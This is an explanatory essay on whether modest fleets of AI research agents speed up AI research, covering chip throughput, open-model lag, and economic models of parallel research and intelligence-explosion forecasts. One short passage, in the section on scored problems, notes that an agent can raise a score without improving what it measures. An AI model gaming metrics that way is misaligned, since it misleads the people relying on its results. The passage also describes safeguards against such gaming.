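# Do Modest Fleets of AI Research Agents Speed Up Research?

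## What counts as a modest fleet and as a speedup

AI research agents are copies of an AI model that do research on a computer. An agent takes a task, reads code and papers, writes programs, runs tests and uses the results to choose its next step, often for hours at a time. An actor's fleet is all the agents it runs at the same time. A trained model is a file, so anyone who has the file can run as many copies as their chips have room for. A leading laboratory may have room for hundreds of thousands, while a university group that downloads an openly released model may have room for a few hundred. A modest fleet is a few dozen to about a thousand agents, and researchers disagree about whether a fleet of that size speeds up research much beyond what a good human team achieves.

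### From chips to copies

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are short fragments of words. An agent sends the model its full history, gets back a short reply such as a command to run, waits while the command runs, and then sends the lengthened history back. *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, describes 393 recorded coding sessions of this type. The median request had 142,016 input tokens and 444 output tokens. Most requests cannot start until an earlier one has finished, so extra chips let an actor run more agents at once but do much less to speed up any single agent.

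One chip serves many agents at once by processing their requests in batches. The size of a fleet follows from a short formula:

agents = chips × tokens per second per chip ÷ tokens per second per agent

DeepSeek V4 Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is an open-weight model of 1.6 trillion parameters, meaning that anyone can download and run it. In May 2026 SemiAnalysis ran it on NVIDIA's GB300, a data-center chip that comes in linked racks of 72. *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* reports that each chip handled 6,182 tokens per second while each user received 27 tokens per second. The 6,182 includes tokens the model reads as well as tokens it writes. The test sent in 8,192 tokens for every 1,024 that came out, so only about 687 of the 6,182 are output. Dividing 687 by 27 gives about 25 agents per chip, so 12 chips run 300 agents. Dividing the full 6,182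 by 27 would give 229 agents per chip, about nine times too many.

A direct measurement gives a higher number than 25. *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026), by Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models and hardware, replays real coding sessions against a system and adds simultaneous agents until the service becomes too slow. NVIDIA reports 57.5 DeepSeek V4 Pro agents per GB300 chip in that test and 1.4 per chip on the H200, its previous generation. The GB300 figure probably exceeds 25 because agents pause for their tools and keep re-sending the same history, which the system stores instead of reprocessing. The required speed may also have been lower. NVIDIA gives it as 30 tokens per second per agent, and Artificial Analysis gives it as 20. Tuning explains part of the gap between the two chips, since NVIDIA submitted the GB300 setup itself, while Artificial Analysis built the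 H200 setup and says that setup may have more room to improve.

| Agents at once | GB300 chips, by the division (25 per chip) | GB300 chips, as measured (57.5 per chip) | H200 chips, as measured (1.4 per chip) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 12 | 6 | 215 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 18 | 715 |
| 300,000 | about 11,800 | about 5,200 | about 214,000 |

Hundreds of agents can run on a small number of current chips. The 12 GB300 chips needed for 300 agents cost about $760 a day at $2.65 per chip-hour, SemiAnalysis' estimate for a large owner. In practice nobody buys only six or 12, because the model's parameters fill about 800 gigabytes and one chip holds 288, and because the rates in the table come from racks whose chips share the work. A full rack at the measured rate runs about 4,100 agents, which is more than a modest fleet. An actor running a few hundred agents therefore rents part of a rack, owns a couple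 of hundred older chips, or keeps most of its hardware for other things, such as the experiments that the agents launch.

Running hundreds of thousands of agents takes roughly 70 to 160 racks of GB300s, or more than 200,000 H200s, which is the scale of a leading laboratory. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from Forethought, a research organization that studies the arrival of advanced AI, estimates that an actor with enough computing power to train a frontier model could afterwards use it to run "probably hundreds of thousands" of copies, each producing about ten words per second. That is an upper limit, because a laboratory also needs computing power to serve customers and train new models.

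The counts also depend on how fast each agent must run. A chip can serve many agents slowly or a few quickly, a choice that SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* compare to one between a bus and a race car. For a later version of DeepSeek V4 Pro on agent traffic, SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T* reports that a GB300 chip processes 82,770 tokens per second in total, nearly all of them input, when each agent receives 103 tokens per second. When each agent receives 234, the total drops by more than 90%, to 6,029. Newer hardware will change all of these figures. NVIDIA claims that its next system, Vera Rubin, will have up to 30 times the GB300's throughput per megawatt, but SemiAnalysis has yet to review the measurements.

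### How far behind the openly released models are

An actor with few chips of its own and no access to a laboratory's private models has to work with open-weight ones. These trail the best closed models, and estimates of the lag vary with the test. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index. In May 2026 it put the average lag since January at four months, or 8 index points, about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists longer lags in later, narrower estimates: about seven months on a test of visual reasoning (September 2026) and six to seven months on cyber capabilities (October).

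It is unclear whether the gap between open and closed models is closing. AISI, the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, measured a gap of four to seven months on cyber tasks in 2026, down from six to ten for earlier models. But *Latest open artifacts (#21)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) reports that an assessment of DeepSeek V4 by CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found the distance to the US frontier growing over time. CAISI later judged GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, to be probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed US models. The essay *How far behind are open models?* compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers cannot train towards, and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that faulty hosting of the open models by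 outside companies may account for part of the difference.

None of these figures measures research ability. The nearest hint is AISI's finding that the open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model four months older on short cyber tasks and one seven months older on long exercises. Research consists of long tasks, so a lag of half a year or more seems a better guess for research agents than four months. That lag need not severely limit them. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the newest open models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic, a leading closed developer, built its revenue.

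### Three meanings of speedup

A speedup is how many times faster a stated research result arrives than with a stated baseline, but people use the word for three different measurements.

The simplest kind of speedup is finishing a fixed task sooner. If a team needs ten days to test a set of ideas and a fleet needs half a day, the speedup is 20. Another kind is getting a better result in the same time, as when the fleet also takes ten days but tries 20 times as many ideas. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* distinguishes between the two. Its interviewers described a company with abundant AI workers, each 30 times faster than a person. They asked AI researchers to think of a past project of at least a month and say how much sooner it would have finished there, and whether its quality could have been higher.

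The last meaning of speedup is faster progress across a whole line of research over months or years. Forethought's 2025 report estimates that the efficiency of AI software doubles about every six months. Its ballpark estimate is that fully automating AI research might at first shorten this to a month or two, a speedup of three to six times. That estimate assumes a workforce that Forethought likens to millions of top researchers.

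A fleet can speed up a fixed task far more than it speeds up research progress. Suppose a line of research moves in rounds. Each round starts with a batch of small tests, which takes the human team ten days and the fleet half a day, a speedup of 20. A large training run follows, which takes 30 days whoever starts it. The run is a serial step, meaning that it cannot begin until an earlier step has finished, and its result is needed to choose the next batch of tests. A full round therefore takes the team 40 days and the fleet 30.5, so the fleet's speedup in the rate of progress is 1.31. A thousand times as many agents could raise that only to 1.33. The fleet could still gain by testing more ideas before each large run, but only to the extent that the extra ideas are useful, and each added researcher tends to contribute less than the one before.

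### The human baseline

A speedup has to be measured against a baseline. For a modest fleet, a fair baseline is a good human team of about 30, the size of a strong academic group or a well-funded young company. Three hundred agents working around the clock supply 7,200 agent-hours a day, or 900 eight-hour workdays, while the team supplies 30.

The fleet is not equal to 900 researchers, because an agent-hour and a researcher-hour may not be worth the same. Forethought points out that the first AI systems able to do all AI research work might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought. If an agent needs a thousand hours to match one researcher-hour, the fleet's 900 workdays amount to less than one researcher's workday. The fleet contributes more than the team only if an agent-hour is worth more than a thirtieth of a researcher-hour. That ratio surely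 varies by task. It may heavily favor agents for writing a test script, but not for spotting that a promising result comes from a bug.

The exchange rate also doesn't cover some work. Epoch AI once estimated that OpenAI could deploy the equivalent of about 7 million "digital workers", but warned against reading this as 7 million jobs, because people can do many tasks that current systems cannot do with any amount of computing power. If such a task comes up in the middle of a research project, the other agents wait for a person to finish it. The 7,200 agent-hours run in parallel within one day, so they cannot replace a chain of steps that takes a month. The agents are also copies of one model and share its blind spots, so the three-hundredth opinion is worth less than it would be in a group of 300 people.

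### Problems with a score and problems without

How much adding agents can make up for these weaknesses depends a good deal on whether the fleet can tell which attempts succeeded. A scored problem is a research problem where each attempt can be rated automatically, and a typical example is tuning the software that runs a model on a chip. Artificial Analysis reports that setups for DeepSeek V4 Pro improved almost daily after the model's release, and each setup can be scored by how many agents it supports per megawatt. A fleet can work on such a problem with little supervision. For example, 300 agents can each try a different change, and the highest-scoring result becomes the next starting point.

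However, an agent can raise a score without improving what it is meant to measure. Artificial Analysis guards against this by checking the accuracy of the model's answers, so that nobody can gain speed by degrading them, and by keeping its test sessions private, so that nobody can tune a system to those sessions alone.

In open-ended research, choosing the question and judging the result are part of the work. For the same benchmark, somebody first had to decide that agents per megawatt was worth measuring instead of running the older tests with fixed-length requests. Artificial Analysis spent a year working with chip companies, developers and buyers on the design. A fleet can produce 300 proposals for such a benchmark in an afternoon, but no automatic measure could rank them, so someone with good judgment has to read them, which can take up the time the fleet saved. Most measurements of research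 fleets so far cover fewer than ten agents on scored problems, so a claim about hundreds of agents on open-ended research extrapolates in both fleet size and type of problem.

### The answers in dispute

Some expect little more from a modest fleet than from a good team. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that the chips available for experiments limit a laboratory's output and that running AI researchers takes chips away from those experiments. It concludes that a laboratory should run no copies of a digital researcher whose ideas are no better than the best human's. That conclusion assumes each copy uses many chips. With 25 agents to a chip, an actor with 500 GB300s gives up less than 3% of them to run 300 agents, so the objection has to rest on the shortage of experiments, not on the chips the agents use.

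The opposite view is that a modest fleet provides most of the speedup a huge one would. If each added agent contributes less than the last, the first few hundred do the most valuable work, and a laboratory with a thousand times as many agents does research only somewhat faster. People who hold this view can accept much of the argument about experiments, since a shortage of experiments would also slow the huge fleet.

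A third position is that the answer depends on the problem. A few hundred agents might make a lot of progress on a scored problem whose tests take minutes, but add almost nothing to a project that advances one month-long training run at a time and needs a person to judge whether the result matters.

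## Models of what each added researcher contributes

People who disagree about modest fleets mostly disagree about how much the 300th agent adds, and how much more a fleet would add if it grew from 300 agents to 300,000. Economists, computer scientists and statisticians have formulas for such questions, and the results differ widely. In all of these formulas, N is the number of researchers working at the same time. For simplicity, the calculations here count each agent as one full-time researcher.

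### The power law

Growth economists commonly assume that research progress depends on the number of researchers raised to a power:

rate of progress = constant × N^λ

The parallelization exponent λ (lambda) measures how well researchers can work in parallel. If λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ = 0.4, doubling it makes progress 1.32 times as fast, so 300 researchers are 9.8 times as fast as one, and 300,000 are 155 times as fast.

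Duplicated work, which economists call "stepping on toes", is the usual reason for an exponent below 1. The economist Phil Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, contrasts research with manufacturing. A manufacturer who doubles the workers, machines and land can at least double output, but a second research team that finds the same algorithm as the first adds almost nothing, because everyone can already use the first team's version. Added researchers speed up progress only as far as they find different and useful things to do.

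An actor with a fleet usually has human researchers too. Adding 300 agents to a team of 30 multiplies the headcount by 11, and 11^0.4 is 2.6, so the enlarged team works 2.6 times as fast. Adding 300,000 agents multiplies the headcount by about 10,000 and the pace by 40. If each agent contributes only a tenth as much as a researcher, the speedup falls to 1.3 for the small fleet and 16 for the large one.

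Research also slows down for a reason that has nothing to do with how many people work at once. Researchers find the easy ideas first, and each further improvement takes more effort. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a paper whose 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, give this effect an exponent of its own:

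dA/dt = A^(1−β) × N^λ

A is the quality of AI software, and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises. λ describes how that speed changes when more people work at the same time, and β (beta) describes how much harder ideas become to find as software improves. With β = 1 and a constant team, each doubling of A takes twice as long as the one before.

Suppose a team of 30 doubles the efficiency of a piece of software in a year. With β = 1, it needs two more years for the next doubling. If the team adds 300 agents and λ is 0.4, the first doubling arrives after 4.6 months instead of 12, and the second after 13.8 months instead of 36. The agents speed up both doublings by a factor of 2.6, which is the same for any β because harder ideas slow both teams alike. Within one year, however, the enlarged team completes only 1.85 times as many doublings, reaching 3.6 times the starting efficiency instead of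 twice.

### The exponents that forecasters assume

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulate what happens after AI takes over all the research work at an AI company. They set λ at 0.6 and give equal weights of 0.5 to researchers and to computing power for experiments, which they hold constant. The exponent on the number of researchers is therefore 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. With thirty times as many copies of the AI, software progresses 2.8 times as fast. If each copy instead thinks thirty times as fast, software progresses 5.5 times as fast, because faster thinking doesn't add duplicated work. They vary the combined exponent between 0.15 and 0.6 in their simulations, and they write that they know of no good evidence for the value of λ.

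Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40, which implies increasing returns to added researchers, so doubling the workforce makes progress 2.6 times as fast. They got this value by averaging Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three subfields of AI research. Chan and colleagues' main text names duplicated effort as a cause of diminishing returns, which is hard to reconcile with an exponent above 1. The 2025 Forethought report on a software intelligence explosion, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, falls in between. According to the futurist Ramez Naam, twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers in its illustrative model, so λ is 1.

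The choice of exponent makes an enormous difference to what a fleet adds to a team of 30:

| Exponent on the number of researchers | Speedup from adding 300 agents | Speedup from adding 300,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 1.4 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 2.1 | 16 |
| 0.6 | 4.2 | 251 |
| 1 | 11 | about 10,000 |
| 1.4 | 29 | about 400,000 |

Chan and colleagues suggest checking one's intuition by imagining today's AI companies with a tenth of their researchers, and expect that progress would slow dramatically. With an exponent of 0.3, the pace would halve. With an exponent of 1.4, a year's worth of progress would take 25 years, which seems far too long.

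The exponents differ so much because historical records provide little evidence of their values. If the number of researchers in a field and the quality of its software each grow by a steady percentage every year, the formula requires λ times the growth rate of researchers to equal β times the growth rate of software quality. Economists can then calculate the ratio λ/β from the two growth rates, but many pairs of λ and β fit the records equally well. The ratio is 0.3/0.25, or 1.2, for Davidson and Houlden and 1.40/1.01, or about 1.4, for Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson. This ratio, which determines whether fully automated research would keep accelerating, is similar in the two papers. The value of a fleet of a given size depends on λ itself, which differs almost fivefold between them.

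Computing power also grew over the same years as the number of researchers. Chan and colleagues note that estimates may therefore credit researchers with gains that more chips made possible. They add that economists have tested such formulas on growth of a few percent a year, and that the formulas fail for huge workforces, since they imply that an infinite workforce would make infinite progress in finite time. The bottom right corner of the table is best read as a sign of that failure.

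### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law comes from computer design, where engineers wanted to know how much faster a program would run on many processors. Gene Amdahl made the argument in 1967. Part of any job consists of serial steps, which take the same time however many processors or people are available, and the rest divides evenly among them:

speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

Here s is the share of the job's time that serial steps would take if one researcher did everything. As N grows, the term (1 − s)/N shrinks towards zero and the speedup approaches 1/s. With s = 5%, the limit is 20. Nineteen researchers reach half of that, 300 reach 18.8, and 300,000 reach 20.0, so the thousandfold increase from 300 to 300,000 raises the speedup by 6%.

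The same law gives the limit of 1.33 in the earlier example of a 30-day training run, with s = 75% and the human team as the baseline.

A huge fleet has a substantial advantage over a small one only if the serial share of the work is tiny. At a serial share of 1%, 300 researchers reach a speedup of 75 and 300,000 reach 100. A fleet of 300 falls below half the maximum possible speedup only when the serial share is less than about a third of one percent, or less than two weeks of a project that would take one person ten years.

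The share s in the law depends on what counts as the job, so it is easy to set it too high. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), an analysis of human effort in AI-assisted work, uses the novel part of a task as s, on the view that AI removes routine difficulty and leaves the novelty. It also cites John Gustafson's 1988 counterpoint that people who get more processors often enlarge the problem instead of finishing the old one sooner. If a fleet of 300 spends 5% of its own time on serial steps, it does 285 times as much work as one researcher would in that time, and a fleet of 300,000 does 285,000 times as much. But these figures include duplicated and useless work, so they are upper limits on what the fleets add to progress.

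Large teams also have to communicate, and Frederick Brooks observed in 1975 that the effort this takes grows with the square of the team's size. Thirty people form 435 pairs, 300 agents form 44,850, and 300,000 agents form about 45 billion. A fleet can avoid most of this communication if every agent reports to one coordinating agent, but each result then waits until the coordinator has read it, which makes s larger.

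### The best of many independent runs

The simplest way to use a fleet is to give every agent the same problem, keep the agents from seeing one another's results, and take the best answer. These are independent runs. If the quality of the answers follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with average μ and standard deviation σ, then

expected best result = μ + σ × m(N)

where m(N) is the expected size of the largest of N random draws, counted in standard deviations above the average. It is 2.0 for 30 runs, 2.5 for 100, 2.9 for 300, 3.2 for 1,000 and 4.6 for 300,000. For large N it grows roughly as the square root of 2 × ln N, which is very slowly.

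Suppose that agents each try to make a training program faster, and that their attempts save 2% of the running time on average, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The best of 30 attempts saves about 4.0%, the best of 300 about 4.9%, and the best of 300,000 about 6.6%. If each round starts from the previous round's best version and takes the same time whatever the fleet's size, a fleet of 300 advances about three-quarters as fast as a fleet of 300,000, but only 1.2 times as fast as a group of 30.

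Real fleets may gain less than this. Copies of one model tend to make similar attempts, and a correlation of 0.75 between attempts halves the gain from picking the best one. An unreliable score also reduces the gain, because some attempts win by luck. If the score's random error is as large as the true variation between attempts, the winner's true advantage over the average is about 71% of what the formula gives.

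The bell curve may also be too pessimistic, because in some kinds of research most attempts achieve little and a few achieve a great deal. If the probability that an attempt exceeds quality q falls as q^−2.5, the expected best of N attempts grows as N^0.4. Independent runs then follow a power law with λ = 0.4, and the large fleet keeps a large advantage.

### Trammell's ceiling

Under a power law, an actor with enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell finds this implausible and gives the example of a factory that builds robots. No number of engineers could double its productivity in the next ten minutes with today's tools, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably in several rounds. The limit depends on their tools, since an accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once.

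He calls such tools parallelization technology, meaning whatever lets researchers divide up work, coordinate it and put the results together. One example is the software with which Anthropic runs teams of agents. Effective research then depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for using them in parallel. If P is the number of researchers that present technology can keep usefully busy, a simple version of the idea is

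rate of progress = constant × (the smaller of N and P)^λ

A fleet smaller than the ceiling P follows the same power law, and agents beyond P add nothing until the technology improves. With λ = 0.4 and P = 1,000, a fleet of 300 works 9.8 times as fast as one researcher, and a fleet of 300,000 works 15.8 times as fast. With P = 100, both fleets work 6.3 times as fast. Trammell gives no value for the ceiling and writes that researchers have barely studied it.

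Trammell names two things that lower the ceiling in AI research. Some calculations in an experiment must wait for earlier ones, so extra chips let a laboratory run more experiments at once but don't make any of them shorter. Agents also have to avoid repeating each other's plans, learn from each other's results and divide the promising directions among themselves. AI researchers may be easier to coordinate than people, because every new copy can begin with the same knowledge and read the others' code and logs. The ceiling could therefore jump when AI takes over research from humans. But he considers the shared biases of today's copies a severe limitation, which developers might later reduce by training for variety.

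The ceiling's long-run effect depends on how fast it rises, and Trammell separates three cases. If parallelization technology improves as fast as the workforce grows, the ceiling never limits progress. If it lags behind the workforce but still outpaces technology in general, progress accelerates more slowly than the power law predicts. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, more agents may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. These cases concern fleets that keep growing, whereas for an actor who stays at 300 agents, it matters only whether the ceiling is already above 300.

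Trammell proposes testing this by giving progressively larger groups of agents the same problem for the same length of time. One example is making the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficient. A fixed period helps separate the effect of duplicated work from that of ideas getting harder to find, which are difficult to tell apart in a long project. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would then measure how much those tools raise the limit on what adding agents can achieve.

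### A fleet of 300 beside a fleet of 300,000

The next table applies all four models to both fleets. For a fleet alone, the columns compare it with one researcher. For a fleet with a team, they compare the enlarged team with the 30 people alone. Independent runs improve quality instead of pace, so their figures are standard deviations above the average attempt for a fleet alone and above the best of 30 attempts for a fleet with a team.

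| Model | 300 alone | 300,000 alone | 300 with a team of 30 | 300,000 with a team of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, λ = 0.4 | 9.8 times | 155 times | 2.6 times | 40 times |
| Amdahl's law, 5% serial | 18.8 times | 20.0 times | 1.5 times | 1.6 times |
| Ceiling at 1,000 researchers, λ = 0.4 | 9.8 times | 15.8 times | 2.6 times | 4.1 times |
| Best of N independent runs | 2.9 | 4.6 | 0.9 | 2.6 |

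A fleet of 300,000 agents is 16 times as fast as a fleet of 300 under the power law, but only 6% faster under Amdahl's law. The limit that keeps a modest fleet from adding much to a good team therefore also removes most of the huge fleet's lead. Someone who thinks that 5% of research is serial should expect 300 agents to make a team of 30 about 1.5 times as fast, and a leading laboratory with 300,000 agents to do hardly better. Someone who expects that laboratory to be much faster because it has more agents is relying on something like a power law, under which 300 agents still make the team 2.6 times as fast.

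A pessimist about modest fleets can hold that 300 agents and 300,000 agents would both add little. If the ceiling is 100 researchers, either fleet makes the team 1.6 times as fast. But a pessimist who thinks 300 agents are nearly useless because research is hard to divide cannot easily claim that 300,000 would transform it.

Most research probably has both serial steps and duplicated work. If 5% of the work is serial and the rest speeds up as a power law with λ = 0.4, the team becomes 2.0 times as fast with 300 agents and 5.2 times as fast with 300,000. Together, these limits remove some of the small fleet's value and most of the large fleet's.

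### Naam's case for weaker returns

In October 2026 Naam argued that teams of agents do far worse than the forecasters assume. He ranks returns by how quickly the input needed for further gains grows. Under a power law, doubling the output takes four times the input if the exponent is 0.5, 32 times if it is 0.2, and 1,024 times if it is 0.1. Under logarithmic returns, every tenfold increase in input adds the same amount, such as five points on a test. Under sub-logarithmic returns, each tenfold increase adds less than the last, and the gains may stop.

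He puts the clearest evidence on larger teams of agents in the logarithmic and sub-logarithmic classes, though he admits that the experiments are few and imperfect. He contrasts this with the paper by Chan and colleagues, in which each doubling of labour brings a 2.6-fold gain. He also cites internal company records, such as OpenAI's, in which the use of AI has risen far more than the number of experiments.

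If returns are logarithmic, 300,000 agents gain only about 2.2 times as much over a single agent as 300 agents do. Going from one agent to 300 is about 2.5 tenfold increases, and going from one to 300,000 is about 5.5. The best of N draws from a bell curve grows even more slowly than the logarithm of N, so independent runs on a problem whose results follow a bell curve belong in his lowest class.

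But percentage scores can make returns look weak. They cannot exceed 100, so the gains in points must shrink near the top, however well the agents share the work. If one agent fails half the tasks in a test, and the failure rate is proportional to the number of agents raised to the power −0.4, then ten agents score 80%, 100 score 92% and 1,000 score 97%. The tenfold increases add 30, 12 and 5 points, which looks sub-logarithmic even though the failure rate follows a power law. Naam describes the prediction error of language models as a power law in the resources used for training, and many test scores as roughly logarithmic in the time that models get to think. Where his evidence on teams consists of percentage scores, it cannot show whether a power law holds.

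Naam accepts that more agents can solve many problems faster, but claims that they help much less with solving harder problems, which is what he means by intelligence. The exponent λ concerns pace, so a curve showing how difficult a problem agents can solve does not measure λ directly.

A fleet's speedup can follow a power law even if its score grows only logarithmically with the number of agents. Suppose the score rises by 10 points whenever the fleet gets ten times as long, and by 4 points whenever it has ten times as many agents. Ten agents then reach any given score about 2.5 times as fast as one agent, because one agent would need 10^0.4 ≈ 2.5 times as long to gain the extra 4 points. The speedup is therefore a power law with λ = 0.4. A study can detect this only if it records how each fleet's score rises with time, not just the final score.

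The conversion from score to time works only if a single agent would eventually solve the problem. Naam's strongest point is that a single agent might never reach the conceptual breakthroughs he expects self-improving AI to need. In that case, a thousand agents with the same training would probably miss them too, and there would be no speedup to calculate.

Agents can come up with other ideas, but only rarely, and for these the size of the fleet can matter more than any of his curves allow. If one run in 100 finds the solution, 300 independent runs have a 95% chance of finding it, and a larger fleet can add little. If one run in 100,000 finds it, the chance is 0.3% with 300 runs and 95% with 300,000. The huge fleet can then solve a problem that the modest fleet almost certainly cannot, if someone can pick out a correct answer among 300,000.

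## Speed and ability in place of numbers

The formulas so far count researchers and treat them all alike. But an agent may think faster than a person or have better ideas, and a small fleet with either advantage might match a much larger one.

### Three imaginary companies

Greenblatt and Lifland (2025) compare three imaginary AI companies in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*. Each has 10 million H100-years of total computing power. An H100-year is one year's use of an H100, an NVIDIA chip slightly older than the H200.

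| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | median of a leading AI company | a leading AI company after rapid hiring | the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp's 50 years represent one calendar year in which 200,000 copies of an AI model think 50 times as fast as people. Working around the clock accounts for a factor of three in that speed.

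Most people would expect SlowCorp to achieve far less in its week than NormalCorp in its year. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's week. AutomatedCorp has a similar advantage over NormalCorp, with 50 times the working time and a larger, better staff. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would achieve far less should therefore expect AutomatedCorp to progress at least 10 times as fast as NormalCorp. Greenblatt and Lifland's best guess is about 20 times.

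The comparison allows for duplicated work. SlowCorp has a fifth of NormalCorp's staff, and AutomatedCorp has 50 times NormalCorp's. This amounts to assuming λ = 0.7 between 800 and 4,000 people and λ = 0.3 between 4,000 and 200,000, so each increase in staff is worth about a factor of three.

The argument also depends on human speed not being special. Greenblatt and Lifland imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people and whose best researchers only match our median researcher. These aliens could doubt that a human company would be much faster than theirs, and they would be wrong. Someone who expects little from AutomatedCorp has to explain why the returns to faster thinking would drop sharply just above human speed.

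One commenter on the post pointed out that SlowCorp has 625,000 chips per researcher and cannot finish an ordinary large training run, which takes longer than a week. It would struggle partly because its methods evolved for a different balance of people and chips. If the whole field had grown up with few, slow researchers, it would have automated more of its tests and shortened its training runs, and nobody knows how far behind NormalCorp it would be. This is a serious objection, because much of the intuition that SlowCorp is hopeless comes from the sudden mismatch, and a sudden mismatch in the other direction does not help AutomatedCorp.

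Another dispute concerns computing power. Greenblatt and Lifland note that the chips available to AI researchers grew more than ten-million-fold in 12 years without a shortage of people making them useless, so they doubt that a shortage of chips would soon make extra thinking useless. A commenter replied that progress may be limited by the number of experiments near the size of the largest current models, which did not grow over that period because the models grew too. Another commenter accepted the general argument but thought a tenfold speedup more likely than a twentyfold one, since large projects are hard to manage.

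Davidson and Houlden ask nearly the same question about AI that replaces each researcher with 30 copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. Their formula gives software progress 15 times as fast as before. They lower this to a middle estimate of 8, with a range from 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI will already have made some of the easy gains by then.

### What 300 fast copies would keep

Under the post's exponents, and leaving aside staff quality, AutomatedCorp's thinking is worth about 160 times NormalCorp's (50 for speed times 3.2 for numbers). With 300 copies instead of 200,000, and assuming λ = 0.7 all the way down to that size, the figure is still about 8, even though 300 copies are fewer than a tenth of NormalCorp's 4,000 people. At human speed, the same 300 copies would supply only about a sixth of NormalCorp's thinking. The argument therefore holds for a modest fleet only if the copies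 really are fast.

Speed matters more than numbers whenever λ is below 1. If nothing but thinking limits progress, then

rate of progress = constant × speed × N^λ

With λ = 0.4, making agents 50 times faster gives up to 50 times the progress, while running 50 times as many copies gives 50^0.4, or about 4.8 times. One agent at 50 times the speed can do the work of 50 agents by taking their tasks in turn, and it knows the result of each task before it starts the next. Fifty agents at ordinary speed cannot shorten a chain of reasoning in which each step builds on the last.

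But faster copies need more chips. Greenblatt and Lifland assume that a copy thinking 50 times as fast as a person needs about 10 H100s, so 300 such copies need about 3,000 H100s. The same chips could run 15,000 copies at human speed. With λ = 0.4, the 300 fast copies would still progress about ten times as fast as the 15,000 slow ones.

That comparison leaves out the efficiency that chips lose when they serve each agent faster. SemiAnalysis' figures for DeepSeek V4 Pro imply that a chip running each agent 2.3 times as fast serves about 31 times fewer agents. With λ = 0.4, having that many fewer agents slows progress by a factor of four, which outweighs the gain in speed. For this trade-off, buying faster agents is better than buying more agents only if λ is below about 0.24. A small actor can afford some extra speed, but on current chips, running an agent fifty times as fast would cost more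 than fifty times as much.

### Waiting for experiments

Even if faster thinking cost nothing, the time that experiments take would limit the speedup. Suppose a ten-day project consists of four days of thinking and six days of waiting for training runs. Thinking 50 times as fast cuts the four days to about two hours, so the project takes about 6.1 days. The speedup is 1.6, and infinitely fast thinking would raise it only to 1.67.

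The research organization METR (2026) ran into this problem when it had agents try to speed up the training of a small language model. With a single eight-chip machine, the agents spent much of their time waiting between experiments. Giving them four machines and tools for running tests in parallel roughly doubled the rate at which they spent money on thinking, though METR calls this an informal observation.

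A fast agent can use the waiting time to plan. At 50 times human speed, it can do 300 days of human thinking during six days of waiting. If the six days consist of three two-day runs and better planning makes one of them unnecessary, the project takes 4.1 days and the speedup is nearly 2.5. How often this happens depends on how much extra thought improves an experiment. One commenter on Greenblatt and Lifland's post tentatively believes that thinking longer about a design has poor returns.

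In Jones's (2025) *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the gain in any field depends on the share of research tasks that AI performs, its productivity at those tasks and the strength of the bottlenecks. Faster thinking raises AI's productivity, but it does not shorten waiting or the tasks that still need a person.

### Counting ability as extra copies

A more able model might need fewer experiments or find ideas that a weaker one misses. Davidson and Houlden count an improvement in ability as one doubling of AI software if it speeds up research as much as doubling the number of copies would.

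Davidson and Houlden start with training efficiency. If it doubles, a developer can train a model as though with twice the computing power, which forecasters call twice the effective compute. Small machine-learning experiments suggest that this is equivalent to about 1.7 doublings in the number of copies, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. Davidson and Houlden choose 2, so one doubling of training efficiency counts as much as four times as many copies. Half of one of those two doublings comes from needing less computing power to run a model of the same ability. The other 1.5, equal to 2.8 times as many copies, come from greater ability.

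The conversion gives a rough estimate of how much a fleet loses by using an openly released model. Davidson and Houlden put the growth of effective training compute at about tenfold a year, so a model half a year behind the best has about 3.2 times less of it. By their conversion, 300 copies of the older model are worth about 50 copies of the newer one. But extra copies add little under their exponent of 0.3, so a fleet of 300 newer copies progresses only 1.7 times as fast as a fleet of 300 older ones.

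The conversions can fail at several steps. Studies of human productivity cover only the range of human skill, but the method applies them to models outside that range. Errors also compound over many doublings. A model with a thousand times the effective compute would count as about 30,000 copies of the weaker one, but 30,000 weak copies might never have an idea that the strong model has at once. The formula also assumes that adding copies always helps, which may not be true. These two errors could roughly cancel in a forecast, since one understates the strong model's ability and the other overstates the value of more copies. A small actor that runs many copies of a weak model can't rely on this, because both errors exaggerate what those copies can do.

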